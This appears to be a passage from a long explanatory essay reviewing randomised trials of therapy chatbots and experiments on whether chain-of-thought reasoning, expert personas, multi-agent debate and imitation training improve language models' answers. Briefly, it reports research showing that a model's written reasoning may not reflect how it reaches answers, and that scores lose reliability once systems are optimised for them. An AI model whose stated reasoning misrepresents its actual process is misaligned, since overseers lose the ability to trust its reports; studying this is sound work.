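If clients who know they are using a chatbot improve as much as clients of human therapists, neither care nor the belief in it is necessary for treating their problem. If a chatbot does as well as a therapist only when clients think it is human, that belief is what makes it as effective. If human therapists do better even when clients believe both are human, the therapists must be doing something useful that the machine isn't. That would not prove care was responsible, because the therapists might just be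 more skilled. Researchers would have to look at when the advantage arose, such as after a missed session or a quarrel.

It would be hard to justify telling depressed people for weeks that a program was a person. A more honest experiment would randomly vary how often the program reminds clients that it is a program. Researchers could ask clients every week whether they felt the program cared about them, and check whether that feeling changed before their symptoms did, as Kazdin requires of a mechanism.

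Herbener and Damholdt point out that machines may also allow experiments on the relationship that would be unethical with human therapists. Few therapists would agree to be cold to half their patients for three months. A program could tell all clients that it was a program and teach them the same skills, using a warm style with some and a plain style with others. If the warm version led to more recovery, feeling a relationship would have helped people even though they had been told that no person was involved.

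## Do people get better, and does the therapeutic content matter?

People given access to a therapy chatbot usually end up less depressed than people on a waiting list. The advantage tends to shrink or vanish when the comparison group also gets something useful, such as a CBT workbook or an ordinary chatbot. This casts doubt on the idea that the therapeutic content is what helps, but doesn't refute it, because most of the trials that came close to removing that content were small, and the one large trial tested a single conversation.

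Suppose a depressed man uses a therapy chatbot for a month and feels better. He might have recovered anyway. He might also have improved because he expected to, because something answered him whenever he was upset, or because he learned to test his gloomy predictions. Comparing chatbot users with people on a waiting list shows only how the users would have done without any of this. Researchers also have to compare them with people given a chatbot without the techniques, to find out whether the techniques matter, and with people taught the same techniques without a chatbot, to find out whether the conversation does.

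### Against a waiting list

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users to talk for four weeks, and they could keep talking to it for another four without prompts.

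Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Worries about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. Users spent about six hours in total with Therabot.

These percentages measure how far the users' scores fell, not how much further they fell than the waiting group's. Some of the drop would probably have happened on a waiting list too. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compared the results to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. But no group in the trial received outpatient therapy, so he was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies.

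The researchers designed Therabot to combine as many helpful things as possible. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes them on the value of including both evidence-based techniques and the nonspecific factors that contribute to therapy's results. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists their three explanations for its success: its basis in established therapies, its availability at any hour, and its open-ended, personalised conversation. The trial can't show which is right, because the people on the waiting list had none of the three. They also lacked the expectation of immediate help and a research team that checked users' conversations and was ready to step in.

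### Against other help

In 2025, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to twelve weeks of the chatbot Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, 2026). Kai uses acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), according to *Mind Companion* (2026). ACT teaches people to accept unwelcome thoughts while acting on what they value.

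Anxiety, measured on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, fell 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list and 2.17 points more than with group therapy. Depression on the PHQ-9 fell 1.99 points more with Kai than on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

The chatbot seems to have beaten human therapists, but the two anxiety figures are almost identical. Subtracting one from the other shows how group therapy compared with waiting:

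2.15 − 2.17 = −0.02 points.

For anxiety, group therapy did no better than nothing, so it was a weak comparison for Kai. It did help well-being, which improved by about 3.4 points more than on the waiting list (9.16 − 5.72). The trial is good evidence that Kai works better than waiting, but it can't show how Kai would compare with a human treatment that works for anxiety. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, quotes the researchers as saying that conversational AI is "best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool."

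Limbic tested its own app, Limbic Care, against a stricter alternative, a PDF workbook containing the same CBT lessons and exercises. The app's chatbot takes people through this material, offers emotional support, and can suggest exercises to suit a particular problem. The company randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression, none of them in therapy, to use either the app or the workbook for six weeks. The trial was therefore close to an additive study, with conversation as the added component.

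People used the app much more than the workbook but did not improve more. They opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes in it, while the workbook group opened the PDF 3.9 times and spent 16 minutes in it. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.97 points with the app and 2.81 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.70 points with the app and 3.46 with the workbook, though the workbook group had started out slightly more anxious. The two groups did not differ significantly in how fast they improved.

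The published averages and standard deviations imply that the app's advantage for depression was about *d* = 0.04, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.22. Unlike many null results, this one is fairly informative, because it suggests that conversation probably added less than 0.24, the estimated smallest difference that matters to depressed patients.

Both groups may have improved mainly for reasons other than the CBT content, such as natural recovery or answering questions about their mood every week. In the RESiLIENT trial, people who checked their own symptoms and had no lessons improved by 2.46 points, even though they had less room to improve. The CBT content could also explain the improvement, if people can learn it as well from a page as from a chatbot, but it is hard to believe that 16 minutes with a PDF lowered depression by nearly three points. Limbic's trial had no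 waiting-list group, so it can't show which explanation is right.

About 30% of the app group completed at least one "guided session," in which Limbic's chatbot explores a problem and then recommends exercises to fit it. The more of these sessions people did, the more their anxiety fell. Fitting the exercise to the person may have helped, but people who finish an optional session are also likely to be more motivated. People who had done a guided session functioned better at work and socially sooner than people who had read at least some of the workbook, but there was no significant difference in how fast their anxiety, depression or sleep improved. Limbic could test whether the sessions themselves help by offering them to a random half of its users.

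*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a newer, year-long trial. Researchers gave 400 pregnant women and new mothers from ethnic minorities in the United States either access to a chatbot or monthly children's books. After twelve months, depression scores differed by only 0.23 points on the PHQ-9, with an interval from 1.05 points better with the chatbot to 0.59 points worse. Anxiety did not differ either.

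However, this chatbot provided health education rather than therapy. FindATrial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*, a registry entry that matches the trial, describes an educational tool called Rosie that answers health questions. The researchers also didn't select the mothers for distress, so many may have had little to recover from. The trial suggests that a responsive chatbot doesn't improve mood just by being available.

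### Against ordinary ChatGPT

To test whether the therapeutic content matters, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with a general one in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly divided 147 English-speaking adults, none in psychiatric treatment, into three groups. The first used ChatMind, an app that conducts solution-focused therapy. It asks about the user's problem and hopes, then guides them towards a solution or a small first step. The second group used ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had no treatment. The two chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations in three weeks.

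ChatMind lowered PHQ-9 depression scores by 2.67 points more than no treatment did (*d* = −0.47), and ChatGPT lowered them by 2.47 points more (*d* = −0.44). The difference between the two chatbots was negligible (−0.03, in ChatMind's favor). Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale, which also measures how far depression disrupts daily life. Both PHQ-9 reductions were also smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest improvement that matters.

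The trial doesn't establish whether the solution-focused content made a difference, because the confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from −0.46 to 0.39. Ordinary ChatGPT could do almost nothing for depression, with the therapeutic design accounting for nearly all of ChatMind's benefit, or it could be considerably better than ChatMind.

To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers first choose a margin within which differences don't matter. The whole confidence interval then has to fit inside it. Suppose the margin is 0.24 in either direction and the treatments really are identical. For an 80% chance of success, the margin must be at least 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors wide on each side, so

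*n* = 2 × (3.24 / 0.24)² ≈ 365 people in each group.

Kuta and colleagues had 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT. They planned the trial as a pilot that could reliably detect only a very large effect (*d* = 1.24), more than twice the effect of either chatbot.

Many people also dropped out, and the paper gives conflicting figures for how many. By one count, 66% of the ChatMind group did not finish the study, compared with 47% of the ChatGPT group and 44% of the untreated group. By another, 35% to 40% of each group did not complete the final survey. If the first count is right, the ChatMind results depend heavily on assumptions about the people who left, who may have found it unhelpful or felt well enough to stop. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Among people who followed the plan, the ChatGPT group did very slightly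 better on depression, but these groups were no longer randomized.

The comparison with ChatGPT is less of a removal test than it seems, because the researchers asked people to bring their troubles to ChatGPT as they would to a therapy chatbot. Weizenbaum had similarly asked ELIZA's users to imagine they were talking to a psychiatrist. A person who follows this instruction will describe her troubles as a client would, and ChatGPT was trained on enough text about therapy to respond as a therapist would. It might well ask her what else could explain a friend's silence. The comparison therefore tests whether ChatMind's session plan and instructions improve on what a general model does when someone treats it as a therapist. Placebo therapies that closely resemble the real treatment have the same problem.

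### Problems or hobbies

A conversation about something other than the person's troubles is a cleaner comparison. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used one in an experiment with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each participant had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies and interests.

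The advice conversations formed a 2 × 2 × 2 factorial trial that varied three features. The first was *personalisation* (whether GPT-4o had the user's demographic details and answers to earlier questions). The second was *actionability* (whether its advice was concrete or general). The third was whether its prompt was safety-oriented, drawing partly on CBT and goal-setting, or had minimal safety instructions.

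Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, who also got suggestions. Even among people who had rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had talked about their problems scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), and both groups were roughly back where they had started. If the measure has a standard deviation of about 1, as such scores usually do, the trial rules out all but a tiny lasting advantage for talking about problems.

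The early gap may not be a bad sign. The researchers think talking about hobbies cheered people up for a while, and a good therapy session can leave a client feeling worse because it deals with something painful. But the follow-up result is harder to dismiss.

The study still doesn't show that therapeutic conversations are useless. Participants had only twenty minutes of conversation and had not come for treatment, and there was no group without a conversation. Chatting about hobbies may also help in its own right. Persuading someone to take up the guitar again could resemble behavioural activation more than advising them about a difficult manager does. People who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much as people who followed advice about their problems, although people who act on suggestions may be more likely to improve anyway.

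Two of the three switches, including the safety prompt that drew on CBT, made no detectable difference to well-being. This is a weak test of therapeutic content, because a prompt may not change a model's behaviour very much. In Baldo and colleagues' study, descriptions of therapists' techniques brought the models' behaviour only 7% closer to clinicians'.

Personalisation had a small effect, raising the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and their later well-being by 0.05. It was the only one of the three features that let GPT-4o fit its advice to the person, so this gives some support to the idea that responsiveness matters. But people who got personalised advice did no better than people who had talked about their hobbies.

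### The same model with more structure

Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Matters*, built three chatbots on GPT-4o and randomly assigned each of 66 Farsi speakers to one of them for eight days. The participants did not know which version they had. The therapy was the Self-Attachment Technique, in which adults imagine forming a loving bond with their childhood self.

The simplest version had no information about this technique. The second had instructions and exercises for it in one long prompt. The third had the same information, but a program moved the conversation through twelve states, such as asking about a feeling, exploring the event behind it, and explaining an exercise. In several states, the program required a minimum number of messages from the user before moving on, to avoid rushing to a solution.

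People rated the structured version as more natural, at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.04 for the version with only the therapeutic knowledge and 3.21 for the version with neither structure nor knowledge. The three versions did not differ significantly on trust, empathy, satisfaction or the other ratings, though the version with neither had the highest average for empathy.

So adding the knowledge without the structure made no visible difference to how people experienced the chatbot. This fits Baldo and colleagues' finding that models responded more when they had to choose a move than when they only had a description of it. But the structured version also remembered users between sessions, chose exercises to suit them, and wrote shorter messages, averaging 230 characters compared with 409 and 635 in the other versions. The shorter messages alone could explain why it seemed more natural.

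The researchers didn't measure whether anyone's symptoms changed. A more caring manner did affect symptoms in Kaptchuk and colleagues' trial, but that doesn't mean a more natural chatbot will.

### The trials side by side

| Trial | Model | Comparison | Sample | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot, in development since 2019 | Waiting list | 210 adults with or at risk of a disorder | Symptoms fell more with Therabot | Whether the whole package beats waiting |
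| Shoshani and colleagues | Kai, as used in 2025 | Group therapy; waiting list | 995 distressed students | Less anxiety than either group | Whether Kai beats waiting, or a group treatment that did not reduce anxiety |
| Limbic's own trial | Limbic Care, a language model with added clinical software | Workbook with the same CBT content | 540 adults with symptoms | About equal improvement | Whether a chatbot adds to written CBT |
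| Yesil's summary of the mothers' trial | Rosie, a health-information chatbot | Children's books | 400 pregnant women and new mothers | No difference after a year | Whether access to such a chatbot improves mood |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind; ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Each other; no treatment | 147 adults | *d* = −0.47 and −0.44 against no treatment, −0.03 between chatbots | Whether either beats nothing, and only very large differences between them |
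| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Talk about hobbies | 2,302 UK adults | Slightly lower well-being at once, no difference after 2–3 weeks | Whether one conversation about problems beats one about hobbies |
| Elahimanesh and colleagues | GPT-4o | Versions without the structure or the knowledge | 66 Farsi speakers | Structured version seemed more natural | How design affects users' impressions, not their symptoms |

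### What pooling the trials adds

Reviewers have combined trials like these, and their estimates also depend on the comparison group. *Impacts of digital third-wave interventions for adults on wellbeing and mental health* covers online programmes, most of them not chatbots, based on ACT, mindfulness and related therapies. These programmes reduced depression by 0.51 compared with inactive control groups but by only 0.20 compared with active ones.

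*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a November 2026 meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI chatbots. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 on average (interval 0.02 to 0.41), but the interval included zero when the reviewers calculated it more cautiously. The effect on anxiety (0.14) was not significant. Only two of the trials had a low risk of bias.

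*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports the opposite pattern. The chatbots' advantage for depression was larger over books (0.53, from five trials) than over waiting lists (0.19, from three), though reading a book is unlikely to be worse for depression than waiting. The trials tested different chatbots on different people, so the gap may have nothing to do with the control groups. People may also have barely opened the books, which would make that control little different from a waiting list. Limbic's workbook readers spent an average of 16 minutes reading in six weeks.

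Very few trials compare one conversational program with another. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* includes two, both of a program called MYLO. Together they showed no reliable advantage for MYLO on depression, but the interval, from a benefit of 0.58 to a disadvantage of 0.91, rules out almost nothing. Researchers have also only recently begun to examine what their control groups should be. In March 2026, Druart, Faria and colleagues published *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a plan to review the placebos and controls in such trials.

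"AI chatbot" may also be too broad a category to have a single effect. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled eleven trials and calculated a *prediction interval*, the range that would probably contain the true effect in a new but similar setting. It ran from a very large benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58.

### What carries over to newer models

None of the seven trials tested the 2026 models whose conversations Baldo and colleagues analysed. Three of the trials used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. By December 2026, companies had released several generations of more capable models. The results for Therabot date from early 2025.

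Therapeutic content might help people more if a newer model delivered it. If GPT-4o rarely led people through an exercise properly, comparing GPT-4o with and without a therapy prompt is weak evidence about a model that can. But greater general ability may not be enough, since the 2026 models also almost never taught a skill in sessions they led themselves.

We also can't predict whether the gap between therapy chatbots and ordinary ones will grow. A specialised app built on a newer model may be better than ChatMind was, but ordinary chatbots will have improved too, and may already do much of what the app's designers had to add. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out advice that their software flagged as harmful, and Therabot's team watched for emergencies, so their safety results don't automatically apply to chatbots without these safeguards.

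The most useful next trial would combine the designs of Limbic and of Kuta and colleagues. Researchers could randomly assign people to CBT from a chatbot, the same CBT in writing, general conversation with the same chatbot, or general reading. This 2 × 2 design could show whether therapeutic content and conversation each help alone, and whether one can replace the other, as behavioural activation seems to replace cognitive restructuring. The trial would need about 780 people in all to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.2, and about 3,100 to detect an interaction of the same size, which is fewer than the RESiLIENT trial had.

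## Do expert roles and expert-looking reasoning improve a model's own answers?

Testing whether one component of a therapy helps may require a trial with hundreds or thousands of people. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model much faster. For example, they can scramble the model's reasoning on a maths problem, or remove the instruction to act as an expert, and check whether it still gets the right answer.

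Models often answer better when they write out their reasoning. In several experiments, putting the steps in a sensible order mattered more than getting each one right, although correct steps matter more than some of the researchers suggest. Telling a model that it is an expert mostly changes how its answers read. Having copies of a model debate usually works no better than taking a simple vote among them.

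### Reasoning written out step by step

Each word a language model writes depends on all the text so far, including what it has already written. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the model is asked how many are left. A model that answers at once has to do both calculations before it writes anything, while one that has already written "32 + 42 = 74" only has to subtract 35.

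The steps might also help by making the answer longer, which gives the model more computation, or by looking like careful work, which may lead the model to continue in the same way. Researchers have to remove features to find out which ones matter, as in a dismantling study.

### Worked examples with the wrong working

Putting a few worked examples in a model's prompt can get it to reason in steps. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) changed the examples they gave to InstructGPT, a 2022 model, and tested it on 800 school maths problems. In one invalid example, the working calculated how many more chocolates Leah's sister had than Leah, then reached the right answer using a 6 that appeared nowhere in the problem.

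| Worked examples in the prompt | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Reasoning in a scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Reasoning unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues point out that the model kept more than 80% of its performance with invalid examples. But it could solve some problems without any reasoning in the examples, so we should ask how much of the *gain* it kept:

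(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 24.1 / 33.1 ≈ 73%.

About a quarter of the benefit disappeared when the reasoning was invalid, and about three quarters disappeared when it was out of order.

When the model got the right answer after reading invalid examples, its own steps were nearly always valid, so the experiment had removed valid reasoning only from the prompt. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned to reason in earlier training, and that the examples mainly showed it what sort of answer to write.

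Models with more training on such problems depended even less on the examples. None of the changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, whose training included both of the study's tasks. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid examples barely affected ChatGPT or GPT-4 either. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), even good examples can harm the performance of models built to reason at length. These models may treat a new problem as the same as a worked example because the two share some wording, and copy the example's steps or even its conclusion.

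### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead altered a large model's own reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, cut the reasoning off partway, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

The dots were a kind of active control, because they took up as much space as the reasoning but had no content. They didn't improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit didn't seem to come from extra length alone or from the exact words.

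The model relied on its reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the reasoning changed its answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. But reasoning that affects an answer doesn't always improve it. The model also relied fairly heavily on its reasoning for a set of logic questions, and accuracy rose by only one point.

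Larger models relied less on their written steps in most of the tasks. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer version of the test, which corrupts particular steps and examines the model's internal states. It uses only problems the model answered correctly, so it can't show how bad reasoning leads to wrong answers.

### Training on damaged solutions

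By 2025, AI companies were selling *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes go back. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) taught an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to do this by training it on 4,618 correct solutions from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They then damaged the solutions in different ways, trained a fresh copy of the original model on each version, and tested the copies on four sets of maths problems.

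| Solutions used for training | Average score (%) | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | — |
| Correct | 66.3 | +9.6 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | +6.4 |
| No words such as "wait" | 63.0 | +6.3 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | +5.3 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | −54.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −0.6 |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5 | −12.2 |

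Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit, even though every step was still there. The model trained on shuffled solutions wrote at length and used many words like "wait", but it imitated second thoughts without benefiting from them. More than 92% of its answers began with a word such as "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Training on solutions with wrong answers removed a third of the gain, and randomising 70% of the digits removed nearly half. These losses are hard to measure precisely, though. About three quarters of the loss from wrong answers comes from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems, on which the model solved nine instead of twelve.

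The damage was also less thorough than it sounds. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain mostly correct steps. And if 70% of digits are replaced at random with a digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37,

while each wrong digit appears with probability 0.07. A model that learns to predict the most likely digit can therefore still learn a good deal of correct arithmetic. When all the digits are random, the right one is no more likely than any other, which may be why the score collapsed to 2.7%.

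### Searching the wrong maze

In natural language, it is often hard to say whether a step is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by using mazes. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, along with a record of how a standard search method called A\* solved each one. A\* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

*f* = steps taken from the start + estimated steps to the goal.

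The record, or *trace*, lists each square as the search finds it and finishes with it, so a program can check every line.

Some models trained only on the correct paths, others on the trace followed by the path, and a third group on the correct path with a trace from a different maze. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 50,000 mazes and Qwen3-8B, a larger model with prior general training. The table shows how often each model found a valid path in new mazes like those it had trained on and in an unfamiliar type with long corridors.

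| Training | Small model, familiar type | Small model, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar type | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Another maze's trace and correct path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Small models trained on search traces from the wrong mazes did as well as those trained on correct traces. The models trained on the wrong traces wrote out searches that were never valid for the maze they were given, but still gave a correct path. When the researchers trained them further and rewarded only correct paths, their accuracy on familiar mazes reached 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the models that had learned from correct traces.

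This shows that a trace can help a model without describing how the model solves the problem. The traces from other mazes were still orderly searches, though, so the result doesn't show that any text would help. Consistency also seemed to matter, since the models did worse when the researchers swapped only some of the traces than when they swapped none or all of them.

Li and colleagues mixed steps from different problems in one solution, which made it incoherent, whereas each maze trace stayed intact. This may explain why their results were so bad.

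The results for Qwen3-8B are less favourable to meaningless traces. In familiar mazes, learning traces from other mazes along with the paths improved the model no more than learning the paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues still call the results largely consistent with the others, since Qwen3-8B found a path in only 1.3% of familiar mazes before this training. Correct traces added 21 percentage points in the mazes with long corridors, but in cave-like mazes the model did best when it had learned only the paths (61.5%, compared with 53.4% with correct traces and 38.1% with traces from other mazes).

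None of these training experiments used a leading model from 2026. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on such models, because the companies that make the models don't publish their training data.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

Giving a model a role, or *persona*, is a much easier way to make its work look expert. A user might tell the model it is a cardiologist before asking about heart failure. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which roles had small and uneven effects on accuracy, including *Playing Pretend* (Basil and colleagues, 2025).

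Ji and colleagues tested eight more recent models on tasks from real conversations, with and without the role the user had originally assigned. They also added rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. Another language model graded the quality of the answers against a checklist. The table shows how the role changed the scores of five of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Following explicit rules |
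|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |

The losses are more certain than the gains because a program can count commas reliably, while a language model that marks answers for expertise may give high marks to text that only sounds expert. The researchers also warn that roles lead models to make up details such as references, but this effect was small, with scores for avoiding unsupported details falling by less than 2.5 points in six models and rising slightly in two.

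*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Expert roles made answers longer and deeper but less clear and direct, and the extra depth seemed to come more from style than from better facts.

Multiple-choice questions leave less room for style. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%, and that a longer description of the expert lowered it to 66.3%. In one example, they asked a small model for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but when given the role of a maths expert, it began by wrongly adding 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes.

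Roles did help where the result depended on the manner of the response. They improved scores for writing and for pulling information out of a text. On one test, a "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53% to 71%.

Hu and colleagues also compared expert roles with unrelated roles, which served as an active control. In two models trained on another model's reasoning, every role, including those for writing and the humanities, improved scores for reasoning, coding and science. The benefit can't have come from the expertise named in the prompt. The researchers suspect that any long, structured prompt triggers the kind of reasoning these models were trained on.

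### Debate without the debating

Some developers imitate a panel of experts. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often for several rounds. The final answer is usually the most common one. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested the vote without the discussion, using five copies of each model on seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

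| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average score | Llama 3.1 8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine forms of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting works because different copies make different mistakes. If five independent answers are each right 80% of the time, at least three are right with probability

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

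In arithmetic, the vote raised Qwen's accuracy from 81% for a single answer to 99%. Wrong sums tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win with fewer than three votes. In medicine, the vote improved accuracy only from 78.7% to 79.4%, probably because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. Suppose a copy's current view has the weight of *A* answers, a share *p* of them correct. It then reads *n* answers from other copies, each correct with probability *p*. On average, the correct share of its view is now

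(*pA* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

Some copies improve and others get worse, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call this kind of process a *martingale*. The proof assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one, so debate would still help if good arguments were more convincing. But in the experiments, average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

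Debate did better than voting in one case, when the copies were given different roles. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% with the best form of debate and 82.4% with voting, though this is a small gap on one set of questions. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) also reports that the best way to decide depends on the task, with voting ahead by 13.2% on reasoning tasks and consensus ahead by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

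### Copying a stronger model

Developers can also train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers from the best of these models as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse.

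One answer on a technical subject was structured like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but was completely wrong. The raters either couldn't spot such errors or didn't take the time to. Imitation did work on a narrow task, where training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs modelled on one factual test greatly improved a model's score on it.

Two years later, Li and colleagues got a different result with long reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from five problems to seventeen. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44.6% on the same contest.

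The new training data included the work that led to each answer, including false starts. In another comparison, training on 4,600 long solutions raised the same model's AIME score to 40.0%, while training on short textbook-style solutions lowered it to 13.3%. The two sets came from different sources, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

The student also had to be capable already. Llama 3.1 8B gained very little from the same training. Li and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained ones that had several attempts at each problem, where one correct attempt was enough. Training was worth about 2 to 16 attempts. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

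1 − (1 − 0.1)⁸ ≈ 57%.

Training on good reasoning may therefore help a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, Gudibande and colleagues were right that a small amount of imitation can't supply broad missing knowledge, but the models they studied had little ability that better reasoning habits could bring out.

### When form is the active ingredient

The form of reasoning can improve a model's answers because the model's own text affects what it writes next. The order of the steps is part of that form, and putting the sum before the subtraction lets the model use 74 when it subtracts. Shuffling the steps removes this benefit, but deleting the word "wait" mostly doesn't.

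Form can also help by bringing out an ability the model already has, as invalid worked examples did for InstructGPT. For some tasks, form is part of the result, as when a user wants a well-organised email. But it can't supply a fact the model lacks, and a role that makes the answer sound better may only hide that the fact is missing.

Telling a model to act as a therapist should therefore help most with its tone and its use of techniques it already knows. The instruction can't supply the facts about a particular client, so the model has to ask for them.

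## How can a practice be specified so that the working part survives?

A *specification* is whatever tells a system what to do. It can be as short as an instruction to act as a therapist, or it can be a manual, a set of examples, a score or a statement of principles. Any of these can capture the form of a practice and leave out the part that helps people.

In one large tutoring experiment, a chatbot simply told to tutor gave students the answers, and they then did worse on an exam than students who had practised without it. The harm largely disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to give hints and supplied it with teachers' notes. In training experiments, models often behaved better in unfamiliar situations when they had learned the reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it, although OpenAI found little benefit from one version of this approach. Scores for form or immediate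 approval need more caution, because they become less reliable once a developer optimises a system for them.

### Five ways to instruct a tutor

Suppose a student has to find the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The answer is 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, but knowing that won't help her with the next problem. If she works out that parallel lines have the same slope, she can solve the next one too, so we want a tutor who makes her think.

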